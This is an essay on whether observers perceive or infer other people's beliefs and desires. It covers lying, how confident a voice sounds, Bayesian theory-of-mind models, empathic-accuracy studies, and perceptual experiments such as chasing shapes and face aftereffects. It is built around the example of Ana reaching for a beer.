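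Mitchell Green gives expression an equally central role but keeps the idea of evidence. *Self-Expression in Speech* (2021), a paper on his work, quotes his view that expressive speech acts are designed to provide evidence good enough for knowledge of the speaker's state of mind. Gomes notes that Green thinks we can perceive emotions but calls it absurd to say the same of beliefs. So even if Ana's remark expresses her belief as a smile expresses pleasure, her brother may perceive only the remark and know about the belief because of it.

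### What if Ana is lying?

Suppose Ana wants her brother to stay at home, so she tells him, "The shop shuts at nine," though she believes it shuts at ten. He can't perceive a belief she doesn't have, yet she sounds just as she would if she were honest. One could argue from this that he never perceives her beliefs, and that even when she is honest, he hears only what an honest remark and a lie have in common and infers the rest.

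Ana's ability to deceive her brother doesn't show that she conceals her beliefs when she speaks honestly, just as the possibility of hallucinating a fridge doesn't show that we never see fridges. Gomes remarks that mimicking the look of a tomato isn't enough to produce a tomato. On this view, a liar mimics the expression of a belief without expressing one.

Moran and McNeill would object that liars and actors express states of mind that they are not in. In reply, Parrott borrows a distinction from Wilfrid Sellars. Ana's lie expresses *the* thought that the shop shuts at nine, since that is what the sentence means, but it doesn't express *her* thought. David Owens also argues that expressing a belief is a way of acting on it, and nobody can act on a belief they don't have. These are reasonable ways to use "express", but if only honest assertions express beliefs, Ana's brother has to recognise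 that an assertion is honest, and the definition doesn't help him do that.

Parrott tries to meet this difficulty with an example from biology. Harmless hoverflies have evolved to look like wasps, which fools pigeons only because pigeons can recognise wasps. We have to mention that ability to explain why hoverflies look as they do, and Parrott thinks we would be wrong to describe it as an ability to recognise things that are either wasps or hoverflies. Likewise, lies work only because people can recognise honest speech. He concludes that when we hear a genuine expression, we are in a position to know what is on the speaker's mind, even though a good lie would have fooled us.

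The example explains well why lying depends on honesty, but it is less clear that it shows that Ana's brother has knowledge. A pigeon that lives among far more hoverflies than wasps doesn't seem to know that the striped insect in front of it is a wasp, even if its ability evolved to detect wasps. Parrott assumes, without arguing for it here, that people can know something even if they couldn't tell their situation from one in which they were being misled. Even if that is true, it probably matters how common lies are in the hearer's situation. Ana's brother may know what she thinks when they are in the kitchen and she talks about shops, but not when they are playing poker and she talks about her cards. Lying also differs from most other sources of error. Austin wrote that an oasis can deceive us but "cannot lie to us", whereas a liar is trying to mislead us.

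The argument from lying therefore fails to show that honest speech conceals beliefs, but its failure doesn't show that we perceive them. Ana's honest assertion might guarantee that she has a belief without making that belief perceptible. As Gomes points out, we can perceive one thing without perceiving another that is necessarily connected with it.

### Hearing how sure someone is

Ana's voice gives her brother information that isn't in her words. In *I Hear You Feel Confident*, Bricker (2022) reviews evidence that people rapidly and automatically hear how confident a speaker is, mainly from pitch, which tends to fall when speakers are sure and rise when they are not. In studies by Jiang and Pell, listeners could accurately judge speakers' confidence from the tone of simple statements such as "She has access to the building". In other studies, people could hear confidence even in meaningless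 pseudo-speech. When speakers used a neutral tone, judging their confidence took more processing, which the researchers attributed to a slower inference about what the tone implied.

Bricker argues that we keep track of confidence much as we keep track of emotions, whereas we often work out beliefs from what a person can see. For example, if Lucy can see three bananas, we assume she believes there are three. Ordinary language fits this contrast, since someone can sound confident or excited but can't sound "think-y". Bricker concludes that confidence and belief are probably different kinds of mental state. But this argument compares confidence heard in speech with beliefs worked out from a scene, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Ana's belief causes her remark about the shop just as her confidence causes her tone, and her brother can learn what she believes from the remark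 without considering what she has seen. Still, there is good evidence that we can hear some of a speaker's confidence.

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, tested whether honesty is audible in the same way. They played 20 French speakers 880 pairs of nonsense words, altering their pitch, loudness and speed at random. In one session the listeners chose the voice in each pair that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest. Much the same features influenced both judgments. Voices sounded doubtful or dishonest if they were slow, rose in pitch and began each syllable softly.

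Judgements of certainty and honesty diverged when the researchers gave new listeners some context. They told one group of 20 that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen heard certainty in the expected voices, and none showed the opposite pattern. They told another 20 that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight thought the hesitant voices were lying, but seven suspected the confident ones, presumably because a good bluffer would try to sound sure. Goupil and colleagues conclude that judging certainty can be a perceptual decision, but that judging honesty hardly can. This is some of the best evidence that hearing how sure a speaker sounds differs from telling whether she believes what she says. It doesn't show that people who sound sure are sure, because the researchers created the tones artificially.

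Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, studied people who really did differ in how sure they were. They recorded 51 people answering questions as witnesses after watching a film of a staged crime. The witnesses spoke faster and louder, with shorter pauses, when they remembered correctly and when they were more confident. The researchers then played clips of the interviews, all in Swedish, to 277 listeners in Sweden, the United States and India. All three groups told correct statements from incorrect ones better than chance, even though the American and Indian listeners knew no Swedish and could judge only by how the witnesses sounded. But the witnesses were all sincere, and the listeners had been told so, so the study didn't test whether people can hear lies.

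What people hear in a voice also depends on who is speaking. Roche, Asaro and colleagues (2023), in *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence*, report earlier findings that both women and men use rising pitch when they lack confidence, but that listeners are more sensitive to it in women. So if Ana and her brother both speak with rising pitch, she may sound less sure to him than he does to her.

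If Ana says "The shop shuts at ten" with a rising pitch, her brother may hear that she is unsure, and her words suggest what she is unsure of. He would have learned much less from a doubtful face alone. But he still has to connect the tone with the right content. Ana may be unsure whether the shop shuts at ten or half past, whether he means that shop, or whether he is even listening.

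## How much does behaviour leave open, and how often are observers right?

If Ana had kept quiet about the shop, her brother would have had to judge from her behaviour alone. What people do depends on both what they believe and what they want, so an observer who is wrong about someone's belief can usually still explain what they did by attributing the wrong desire to them as well.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, imagine a student, Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and thought the library was open, but he may have been almost certain it was shut and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. The less likely he thought it was to be open, the more he must have wanted the book. If he turns up at midnight on a Saturday, desperation becomes a better explanation. If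 he is carrying a book that is due back the next day, he may know the library is shut and have come to use the night drop box. He walks to the library in every case, but the best explanation depends on the time and on what he is carrying.

We often need to know people's beliefs and desires to interpret the behaviour that is supposed to reveal them. In *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, Malle (2005) thinks we escape this apparent circle because we can understand some behaviour without attributing mental states. For example, we can understand a reach as connecting a hand with an object. We can also often predict perceptions and emotions from a person's circumstances, because perceptions and emotions are reactions to the world. Malle considers beliefs, desires and intentions much harder to identify, because they mainly cause behaviour and can be peculiar to the person. To identify them, we also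 need to know how the person has acted in the past. Beliefs about things in plain view don't fit this division neatly, but Ana's belief about the shop's closing time fits it very well.

### Ana's reach in numbers

We can use probabilities to state the trade-off exactly. Suppose Ana's kitchen has two shelves, with beer on one and juice on the other. An onlooker who knows her tastes gives a probability of 0.7 to her wanting beer and 0.3 to her wanting juice. He has no idea which drink she thinks is on the left shelf, so he gives each possibility 0.5. He also assumes that where she thinks the drinks are doesn't depend on which one she wants. If she thinks the drink she wants is on the left shelf, she will reach left with probability 0.9. If she thinks it is on the right, that probability is 0.1, to allow for absent-mindedness.

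When Ana reaches left, the onlooker updates his view using Bayes' rule. He multiplies the probability of each combination of desire and belief before the reach by the chance that someone with that combination would reach left. He then divides each product by the total of all four, which is 0.5, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Ana wants | She thinks the left shelf has | Before the reach | Chance of reaching left | Product | After the reach |
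|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer | beer | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.63 |
| beer | juice | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| juice | beer | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| juice | juice | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.27 |

Adding the two rows in which Ana wants beer gives 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, the same probability the onlooker started with. He has learned nothing about what she wants, because she was just as likely to reach left if she wanted juice as if she wanted beer. The probability that she believes the beer is on the left has risen from 0.5 to 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, but only because he already thought she probably wanted beer. If he had thought beer and juice equally likely, this probability wouldn't have changed either.

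He has still learned from the reach that Ana's desire and belief probably match. If he later finds out that she wanted beer, he should be 90 per cent confident that she thought the beer was on the left (0.63 divided by 0.70), but only 10 per cent confident if he finds out that she wanted juice.

The probability that Ana wants beer would stay at 0.70 even if she never reached for the wrong shelf by mistake, or if she made the same reach every evening for a month without changing her mind about which drink is on which shelf. Someone who wants beer and thinks it is on the left will behave just like someone who wants juice and thinks the juice is on the left, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more carefully or for longer.

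Suppose the onlooker saw Ana put the beer on the left shelf an hour ago, and so thinks there is a 0.95 probability that she believes it is there. Before the reach, the four rows have probabilities of 0.665, 0.035, 0.285 and 0.015. Multiplying these by the same chances of reaching left gives 0.5985, 0.0035, 0.0285 and 0.0135, which add up to 0.644. The rows in which she wants beer contribute 0.602 of that 0.644, so the probability that she wants beer rises from 0.70 to about 0.93. If he had been equally confident that she thought the juice was on the left, the same reach would have lowered the probability that she wants beer to about 0.28.

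The same arm movement can therefore be strong evidence that Ana wants a beer, strong evidence that she doesn't, or no evidence at all, depending on what the onlooker already knows about her. His background knowledge determines which desire he can infer, and the reach supports that inference only in combination with it.

Ordinary vision has a similar problem, so this doesn't refute direct perception. A cup's image on the retina would fit countless arrangements of surfaces, and the visual system settles on one by relying on assumptions, such as that light usually comes from above. But these assumptions are general, and the onlooker needs to know where Ana in particular thinks the beer is. When she is at the open fridge with the bottle in view, he can get this from the scene. Otherwise he has to get it from memory, and it is hard to see how it could then be part of the way her arm looks.

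### Davidson's requirements and the problem of Thursdays

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could in principle discover someone's beliefs and desires from what they do and say. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, explain that Davidson took decision theory as his model. Decision theorists work out people's preferences from their choices by assuming that the preferences fit together rationally. Davidson similarly held that anyone's mental states must conform to a rational pattern. For example, a person's beliefs must be logically consistent, and the person must agree with the interpreter about which observations support which conclusions. These requirements exclude many explanations of an action. If Ana put the beer on the left shelf and has no reason to think that anyone has moved it, the interpreter can't defend an odd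 explanation of her action by supposing that she now thinks the beer is on the right.

Apperly and colleagues argue that Davidson's account would fail as a description of how people actually understand one another, though he didn't mean it as one. One problem is that an interpreter would have to observe "a potential infinity" of actions. Apperly and colleagues illustrate this with a story that psychologists have told children since the 1980s. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Nearly everyone over the age of five says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he thinks the chocolate is there. But he might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green cupboard. He might even think that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Nothing he does in the story rules this out, so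 we rely on the assumption that he thinks about cupboards much as we do.

The other difficulty is that people aren't perfectly rational. Suppose Ana chooses beer over juice, juice over lemonade, and lemonade over beer. An interpreter who insists on a rational pattern has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, but can't tell which one from the requirement of rationality alone.

The example of Thursdays shows that even a simple attribution goes well beyond the behaviour described, even in a story written to have one right answer. It doesn't show that we never know what anyone believes, because we don't normally require people to rule out every possible alternative before we say they know something.

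### Judging a walk to a food truck

In 2011 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people weigh beliefs and desires together, as the onlooker does in the example of the two shelves. They showed 16 people short animations of a student looking for lunch on a map of a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building can hide one spot from the student. In one animation, he sees the Korean truck near his office, walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. After each animation, participants rated how much he liked each kind of food and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot when he set off.

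Like the participants, most readers will conclude from this walk that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. This judgement is striking because the truck he wanted never appears, whereas the bottle Ana wants is part of the scene.

The researchers compared the ratings with the predictions of a computer model. The model calculates how likely a person with a given combination of beliefs and desires would be to take each path, assuming that people walk no further than necessary to get what they want. It then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the path taken to the likely beliefs and desires. Across the 54 animations analysed, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with participants' average ratings of desires and 0.76 with their average ratings of beliefs. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.) For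 a simpler model, which assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs. For another, in which he had beliefs but never updated them as he walked, they were 0.61 and 0.39.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) analysed 73 of these scenarios and found very similar correlations, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The ratings appear to come from the same 16 people, so this isn't an independent confirmation. The paper also compares the full model with one that ignores reasoning and goes straight from movements to mental states, roughly on the principle that people want what they move towards. This simpler model predicted the belief ratings about as well, with a correlation of 0.77, although its predictions fell mostly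 into two clusters and missed finer differences. It did much worse on desires, with a correlation of 0.62.

In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw the path of someone searching for the best available food cart. They knew the searcher's order of preference but couldn't see the carts, and had to work out where each cart was. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the model based on movement. So people don't seem to rely only on simple links between movements and mental states, at least when they have time to think and a rating scale to fill in.

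We can't tell from the success of a Bayesian model whether observers' judgements are inferences or perceptions, because such models can describe seeing as well as reasoning. Baker and colleagues say that their theory concerns what people compute, not the steps they use to compute it, and they compare it with computational models of vision.

The correlations also don't measure how often observers are right, because they compare people's judgements with a model's. The student is a coloured triangle, so there are no real beliefs or desires to check those judgements against. If real students sometimes take a longer route for no good reason, the model's inferences and the participants' judgements may be wrong in the same way. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate how rational others are.

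The animations also make the task much easier than it is in ordinary life. Participants knew that the student was hungry and that there were only three kinds of truck, so they had to choose among a few possible beliefs and desires. On a real campus, he might have been hoping to run into a friend. Apperly and colleagues object that these models work only in such "toy" worlds, where it is practical to consider every possibility. Researchers have begun to include richer contents. For example, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use a similar approach to interpret sentences about what someone thinks or knows. But someone still has to choose which possibilities to include in the model, and in ordinary life observers must do that themselves.

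The model fitted the belief ratings less well than the desire ratings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. A woman who wants a drink reaches for the glass, for example, but no movement shows as clearly what she thinks is in it. The student's walk shows that a path can also reveal a desire for something absent, but only to people who know the alternatives.

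### Guessing and asking

To find out how often people are right, researchers need to compare their judgements with what the other person had in mind. The psychologist William Ickes devised a well-known way of doing this. A camera records two people talking. Each then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and reports what it was. Each then guesses what the other was thinking or feeling at the moments the other picked out. Researchers score the guesses from 0 to 100 by how well they match the reports.

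Ickes gave typical results in an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011). Two strangers score about 20 on average, close friends about 30, and married couples about the same as close friends, against a baseline of about 5. These figures are rough, and the task is hard because people think about many things during a conversation without giving any sign of them. Still, the scores are low for a task that people feel they perform all day.

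According to *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, studies have consistently found that how accurately people judge what someone is thinking depends more on what that person says than on their body language. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* adds that people who were good at this weren't especially good at common tests of reading nonverbal cues, in the few studies that measured both. Telling that a face is sad seems to be a different skill from telling what the person is thinking, as we would expect if faces often reveal an attitude or emotion without revealing its content.

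People also misjudge which sources of information will help them. In the experiments in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants had to predict a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. They could either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures, and they tended to underestimate how useful looking at the pictures would be.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments and found that trying to take another person's perspective, the usual advice for understanding someone better, did not improve accuracy. About two thirds of the 336 people to whom they described some of the tests expected it to help. In 15 of the experiments, participants took standard tests such as naming the emotion in a face, spotting fake smiles or detecting lies. Those told to adopt the other person's perspective did slightly worse on average than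 those given no such instruction. In nine more experiments, participants predicted such things as a romantic partner's opinions or a stranger's taste in films, and the instruction made no difference on average.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Those who could use any method got an average of 4.90 answers exactly right. Those who first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 3.95. Those who spent the time asking their partner about all 20 statements got 8.60.

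An exact match is a strict test. People who chose their own method, without asking their partners, missed by about one and a half points on average, so they did know something about their partners' opinions. People's confidence is more worrying, because the average number of answers they thought they had got right ranged from 12.6 to 14.8 across the methods. Someone's feeling of simply knowing what their partner thinks is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

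These results apply mostly to detached attitudes. Participants weren't expressing their opinions of the statements when their partners tried to guess them, and many of the thoughts in Ickes's studies probably went unexpressed too. People are presumably right much more often when they say that someone reaching for a bottle in the fridge wants a drink, but these studies didn't measure how reliable such judgements are.

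### Accuracy or agreement?

Apperly and colleagues think that accuracy is the wrong standard for judging such performance. They argue that the available evidence always fits more than one set of mental states, and that people's reports of their own thoughts may themselves be interpretations. On their account, a good mindreader attributes the mental states that other people would recognise as plausible and appropriate. They therefore see mindreading as a kind of coordination, in which people draw on what they have learned from past interactions even when they are alone.

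They describe three stages. First, firm rules exclude some possibilities, such as Anna Karenina having opinions about smartphones. Next, a few plausible candidates come to mind. Which ones depends on a person's history of talking and acting with others, since people who interact a lot come to think of similar things in similar situations. Finally, the mindreader selects the candidate that best suits the context and the group's norms.

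Some of their evidence shows how much context matters. In one study by their colleague Elaine Yeung, 20 people saw a picture of a man with his daughter. Sixty per cent judged that he was focused on what she was saying, and 20 per cent that he was worried about news he had to give her. Another 20 people first learned that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, and 80 per cent of them thought he was worried about the news. The man's face and posture were the same for both groups. Older and younger adults also differed in which interpretation they preferred without context.

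In another study, young adults from varied backgrounds wrote stories about social situations that mattered to them and decided which interpretations were correct. More than 2,600 people then answered questions about the stories. They did better if they resembled the writer, for example in demographic background, but the best performers depended least on this resemblance. Apperly and colleagues take this to show that good mindreaders can adjust to the assumptions of many different people.

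Apperly and colleagues are probably right about how people narrow down the possibilities, but that is no reason to replace accuracy with agreement. A weather forecaster's data are also compatible with more than one outcome, and the better forecaster is still the one who is right more often. Letting the story writers decide the correct answers also makes most sense if they know something that readers are trying to find out. Apperly and colleagues reply that we need only assume that the writers can give accounts that other people would accept as reasonable. But if everyone in the kitchen agrees that Ana wants a beer, and she is fetching it for her brother, they are all wrong. If Ana joined the discussion, they would change their minds because she knows what she was doing.

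One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. Bruno has to choose a birthday present from all the staff for Tulip, the head of his department. He thinks she would like a wine-tasting class best, but he buys opera tickets because he doesn't want to draw attention to her fondness for alcohol. The tickets may well be the more appropriate present, but the wine tasting is still the better answer to what Tulip wants. Apperly and colleagues do say that agreement is only the practical standard of good mindreading, and that their account leaves open what makes an attribution true. Read this way, their account is compatible with the ordinary view that observers are trying to work out what people actually think and want.

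### Would more evidence always settle the matter?

On the ordinary view, the onlooker who can't tell whether Ana wants beer or juice just needs more evidence. Apperly and colleagues find a version of this view in Davidson, for whom there are facts about people's mental states just as there are about an object's weight. The onlooker could swap the drinks while Ana watches, offer her one of each or ask her what she wants. If he kept going, he would eventually rule out all but one row of the table.

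Wittgenstein disagreed, according to Sorgiovanni. He wrote that our uncertainty about other people's pain is "constitutional" and "not a shortcoming". Sorgiovanni takes this to mean that the uncertainty can come from the rules by which we treat behaviour as evidence, and not from a lack of evidence. One such rule is that groaning and rubbing one's cheek is evidence of toothache. These rules can conflict, as when some of a man's behaviour suggests severe pain and some suggests that he is exaggerating. In unusual circumstances, it can also be unclear whether a rule applies, as when a patient groans under anaesthetic. Sorgiovanni says that in such cases even all the possible evidence might not settle the question.

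There could still be a fact about whether the man is exaggerating. Sorgiovanni argues that Wittgenstein distinguished cases where there is no fact about what a person feels from cases where the rules don't decide it but someone with enough experience of people can still know. A friend of the groaning man might see straight away that he is exaggerating but be unable to prove it. The friend would be relying on what Wittgenstein called "imponderable evidence", such as subtleties of glance, gesture and tone.

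This creates a difficulty for Sorgiovanni's reading. If the man's glance and tone are evidence, then all the possible evidence includes them, and that evidence did settle the question for his friend. Sorgiovanni can answer that the friend isn't applying a rule, so the rules still fail to settle it. That is consistent, but the claim is then weaker than it first appears, since it means only that people may have no shared method for resolving their disagreement. Someone could accept this and still think that more evidence would always be enough for a sufficiently experienced observer.

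The main disagreement is over whether there is always a fact about what someone thinks or feels for the evidence to reveal. For many beliefs there plainly is. If Ana reaches confidently for the left shelf, takes down the juice and looks at it in astonishment, it would be unreasonable to still doubt that she expected something else. Wittgenstein's examples of uncertainty are mostly sensations and feelings, such as pain and irritation, and they give us little reason to think that simple beliefs about an object's location are uncertain in the same way.

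Desires are more often unsettled. The table assumes that Ana wants either beer or juice. If she has settled only on something cold, none of its four rows describes her, and an onlooker who kept collecting evidence could become very confident of something false. If her choices among beer, juice and lemonade are cyclic, watching more of them will confirm the cycle without revealing a favourite. The onlooker could ask her which drink she wants, and she would probably answer, but she might be making up her mind as she spoke.

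## Do experiments show that attitudes are processed perceptually?

An onlooker can correctly judge that Ana wants a beer without seeing her desire, and can say he saw it when he inferred it. Butterfill (2015), in *Perceiving Expressions of Emotion*, criticises psychologists who treat such remarks as evidence of perception. People also talk about seeing what an object is worth or where it came from, which is literally true only on a very broad notion of perception. Such reports don't even settle whether we perceive the general greenness that a leaf shares with an unripe tomato, or only particular shades. To find out, researchers have to measure how well people tell colours apart.

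Better evidence would be a perceptual effect that occurs whatever people say or believe. Butterfill gives the example of a thumb that covers part of a drawing. If the visible parts fit a single large triangle, people go on reporting a triangle behind the thumb even when they know there isn't one. Knowledge doesn't correct this expectation, so it is plausibly part of how the drawing looks. Butterfill suggests looking for a similar effect with other people's minds. This would require a perceptual process that follows someone's actions or expressions, works better because it uses information about their mental state, and affects what the observer visually expects. This is a modest standard, since the mental state would only have to affect how the person looks, not have a look of its own as a shape does.

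Ben Phillips proposes a more general test in *Seeing Seeing*. The function of a perceptual process is to represent whatever is stimulating the senses, and the stimulation controls what it represents. Looking at a tree may make you think that it will be bare next month, but this thought fails the test because you can go on thinking it with your eyes shut. A process can also be fast and effortless without being perceptual. Herschbach (2015) notes in *Direct Social Perception and Dual Process Theories of Mindreading* that the answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind automatically, but nobody perceives it.

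### A triangle that gives chase

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a box-like shape. Most viewers told a story in which the large triangle chased the others. In a later study, viewers struggled to describe the film in purely geometric terms even when asked to. Butterfill's objection applies to these descriptions. Heider and Simmel used "perception" for any cognitive response to sensory stimulation.

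In *Visually Perceiving the Intentions of Others*, Helton (2017) nevertheless argues that viewers literally see the small shapes as intending to get away. Fleeing involves an intention to get away. A jogger who hasn't noticed the squirrel scampering after her isn't fleeing from it, because she isn't trying to get away from it. When Helton's young nephew runs off grinning, he hopes that Helton will catch and tickle him, but he is still fleeing because his immediate intention is to get away. Helton thinks that when a connection like this is easy to grasp, anyone who sees one thing thereby sees the other, just as anyone who sees a square sees a closed figure.

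But viewers might only think that the shapes are fleeing. Helton concedes that a thought could feel just as immediate. For example, when asked how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5, most people instantly think of 100 minutes, though the answer is 5. But people can revise such thoughts. Thompson and Johnson found in 2014 that people who gave wrong intuitive answers to puzzles felt relatively unsure of them, and that when given a second chance, these people took longer and changed their answers more often. By contrast, viewers of the film know that shapes on a screen have no intentions, yet the shapes still seem to flee, even to researchers who have watched them many times. Watching cartoons in childhood doesn't explain this, since the Shuar, an Amazonian people who seldom see animation, also interpret moving shapes as living things. Helton concludes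 that the fleeing is a visual illusion, like the lines that look unequal in the Müller-Lyer figure.

The contrast with intuitive thoughts is not sharp enough to support this argument. Helton accepts that a wrong answer to a puzzle can keep seeming right to people who know it is wrong, so an impression can resist correction without being visual. The evidence that the shapes still seem to flee comes mainly from viewers' reports, so Butterfill's objection applies again.

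Experiments that measure what people do are more persuasive. Gao, Scholl and colleagues showed people many identical moving shapes and had them steer one, the "sheep", away from another, the "wolf", that was chasing it. Whether people see a chase in such displays depends on fine details of speed and direction, and Scholl and Gao regard such dependence as a hallmark of perception. But a player could escape the wolf just by noticing that one shape keeps heading for another, which a shape can do without intending anything. Players may see only a pattern that resembles chasing, just as a ball can look as if it is pushing a shadow.

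Helton limits the conclusion to the intentions involved in activities such as fleeing, chasing and fighting. In the film, the things the shapes seem to be chasing or fleeing from are on the screen. If Helton is right, an onlooker can probably see that Ana is after the bottle, just as viewers see that the circle is trying to get away from the triangle. But the film is no evidence that he can see whether she wants it because it is beer or because it is cold.

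### The aftereffects of a frightened face

If you stare at a waterfall and then look at something stationary, it seems to drift upwards, because the cells that respond to downward motion have become less responsive. Merely thinking about a waterfall doesn't cause this adaptation, so researchers often treat adaptation as a sign of perception.

Facial expressions have aftereffects too. In a 2008 study by Butler and colleagues, people stared at a frightened or an angry face and then judged a blend of the two. The blend looked less like the expression they had stared at. (Herschbach describes the shift as going the other way, but it follows the same pattern as the waterfall illusion.) The aftereffect disappeared when the researchers showed the same features without arranging them into a recognisable expression, so people weren't just adapting to curves and edges.

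People also distinguish expressions as if they fell into separate categories. When researchers morph a picture of one expression into another in equal steps, most neighbouring pictures are hard to tell apart, but the two on either side of the boundary between the emotions are easy. Butterfill reviews evidence that even five-month-old babies show this pattern, that it doesn't come from having words for the emotions, and that the brain begins to sort expressions within about a fifth of a second.

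Somogy Varga argued in 2020 that adaptation supports a perceptual account of mindreading. *Direct Social Perception and the Two-Systems Theory of Mindreading* reports Varga's argument that the aftereffects of this adaptation resemble those of colour and motion, which suggests that the observer's beliefs don't affect the process. Joulia Smortchkova disputed this in the same year, arguing that in these cases we perceive, strictly speaking, faces and gestures, not mental states. In *Seeing emotions without mindreading them*, Smortchkova applies Dretske's distinction to emotions: someone might pick out anger visually without recognising it as a state of mind.

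Smortchkova's objection seems right about the aftereffects. The face of an actor feigning fear would presumably produce them just as well as a frightened person's, so they show only that vision responds to a certain kind of face. Varga's side needs evidence that vision sorts expressions by more than the arrangement of the features, and there is some. Butterfill notes that a person's posture can determine whether the same arrangement of features expresses great joy or anguish. In an experiment by Aviezer and colleagues, people described the same disgusted face differently depending on which body the researchers had attached it to.

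Butterfill offers what he calls a "wild conjecture" to explain such findings, which is that vision may sort smiles and frowns as actions, by the outcomes at which the movements aim. Speech perception may work in a similar way. Listeners can identify a speech sound even though its acoustic signal varies with the sounds around it, and on one theory they do so by detecting which sound the speaker is trying to make. If information about a person's emotion helps vision to sort smiles and frowns, emotions would meet Butterfill's modest standard. He thinks the evidence is compatible with this idea but falls well short of establishing it. In 2015 he concluded that we are probably not yet in a position to know whether people ever perceptually experience others' mental states.

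That conclusion concerns emotions, which Butterfill considers among the most likely candidates for perceptual processing. It is hard even to design an adaptation experiment for the belief that there is beer in the fridge, because that belief has no standard look for people to adapt to.

### What can the avatar see?

It may be easier to perceive what people see than what they believe, because the direction of their eyes is visible. In a study by Jenkins and colleagues, people looked at faces gazing slightly to one side. Afterwards, another face with a similar gaze seemed to be looking straight at them. Phillips takes such aftereffects as strong evidence that we visually perceive where someone's eyes are pointing. But we can follow a gaze without representing the person as seeing anything.

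In 2010 Samson and colleagues tested whether we also represent what another person sees. Participants looked at a picture of a room with up to three discs on its walls and an avatar, a computer-drawn person, facing one wall. They had to report how many discs they themselves could see. They were slower and made more mistakes when the avatar could see fewer discs than they could, even though the avatar was irrelevant to the task. In a later study, this interference grew stronger when people had to do a second, demanding task at the same time. It should have grown weaker if they had been deliberately working out what the avatar could see.

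But perhaps the avatar was only directing participants' attention to one wall. Santiesteban and colleagues found similar interference with arrows, which can't see. In *Altercentric Interference in Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking* (2015), Furlanetto, Becchio and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving the avatar goggles. An avatar in goggles should direct attention equally well whether or not it can see through them. The avatar's view interfered when participants believed the goggles were transparent, but not when they believed the goggles were opaque. This is good evidence that people took account of what the avatar could see, though Conway and colleagues reported in 2017 that attention could explain the interference after all.

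The goggles are awkward evidence for perception, because the interference depended on what participants believed about them. A defender of the perceptual view could answer with Phillips's distinction between whether a process starts and how it then runs. He imagines a device that lets you switch off your colour vision before you look at something. If you leave your colour vision on, you can't choose which colours you see, so you are still perceiving them. Beliefs about the goggles might similarly determine whether people represent the avatar's view, but not what they then represent.

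Such representations also seem to be limited. In one version of the task, a numeral looked like a 9 to participants and a 6 from the avatar's position, but this difference caused no interference. Later studies have had mixed results, but people seem more likely to automatically track what someone sees than how it looks to that person.

### Two systems for following minds

Apperly and Butterfill explain this limit with their theory of two mindreading systems, one fast and one slow. The fast system treats an action as directed towards an outcome, such as grasping a ball. It treats people as *encountering* whatever is in a region around them, which depends on the lighting, their distance from things and the way they are facing. It also treats them as *registering* an object in the place where they last encountered it, and predicts that they will act as if the object were still there. If Ana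 puts the beer on the left shelf and her brother moves it while she is out, she still registers it on the left, so the system predicts that she will reach left.

Someone can register an object in the wrong place, just as they can have a false belief about where it is. But registering relates only a person, an object and a place, and leaves out how the person thinks of the object. Ana might believe that the bottle is hers to drink without believing that her brother's birthday present is. The fast system can't represent that, because the bottle and the present are the same object. To represent it, an observer needs the slow system, which represents propositional attitudes but uses more memory and attention and develops later in childhood.

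Herschbach argues that the fast system may be a form of perception. On a common view, perceptual processes are fast, automatic, driven by the senses and insulated from our other beliefs, and the fast system appears to meet these conditions. *Direct Social Perception and the Two-Systems Theory of Mindreading*, a proposal for a conference in June 2026, adds that such perception justifies us in believing that other people have minds, unless we have reason to doubt it. The proposal also holds that this perception does not extend to the content of people's attitudes.

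This may slightly understate how much we can perceive. If an onlooker's fast system represents Ana as registering the beer on the left shelf, it represents something quite specific. That would give him a rough substitute for her belief about where the beer is, though not the belief itself.

### A Smurf with a false belief

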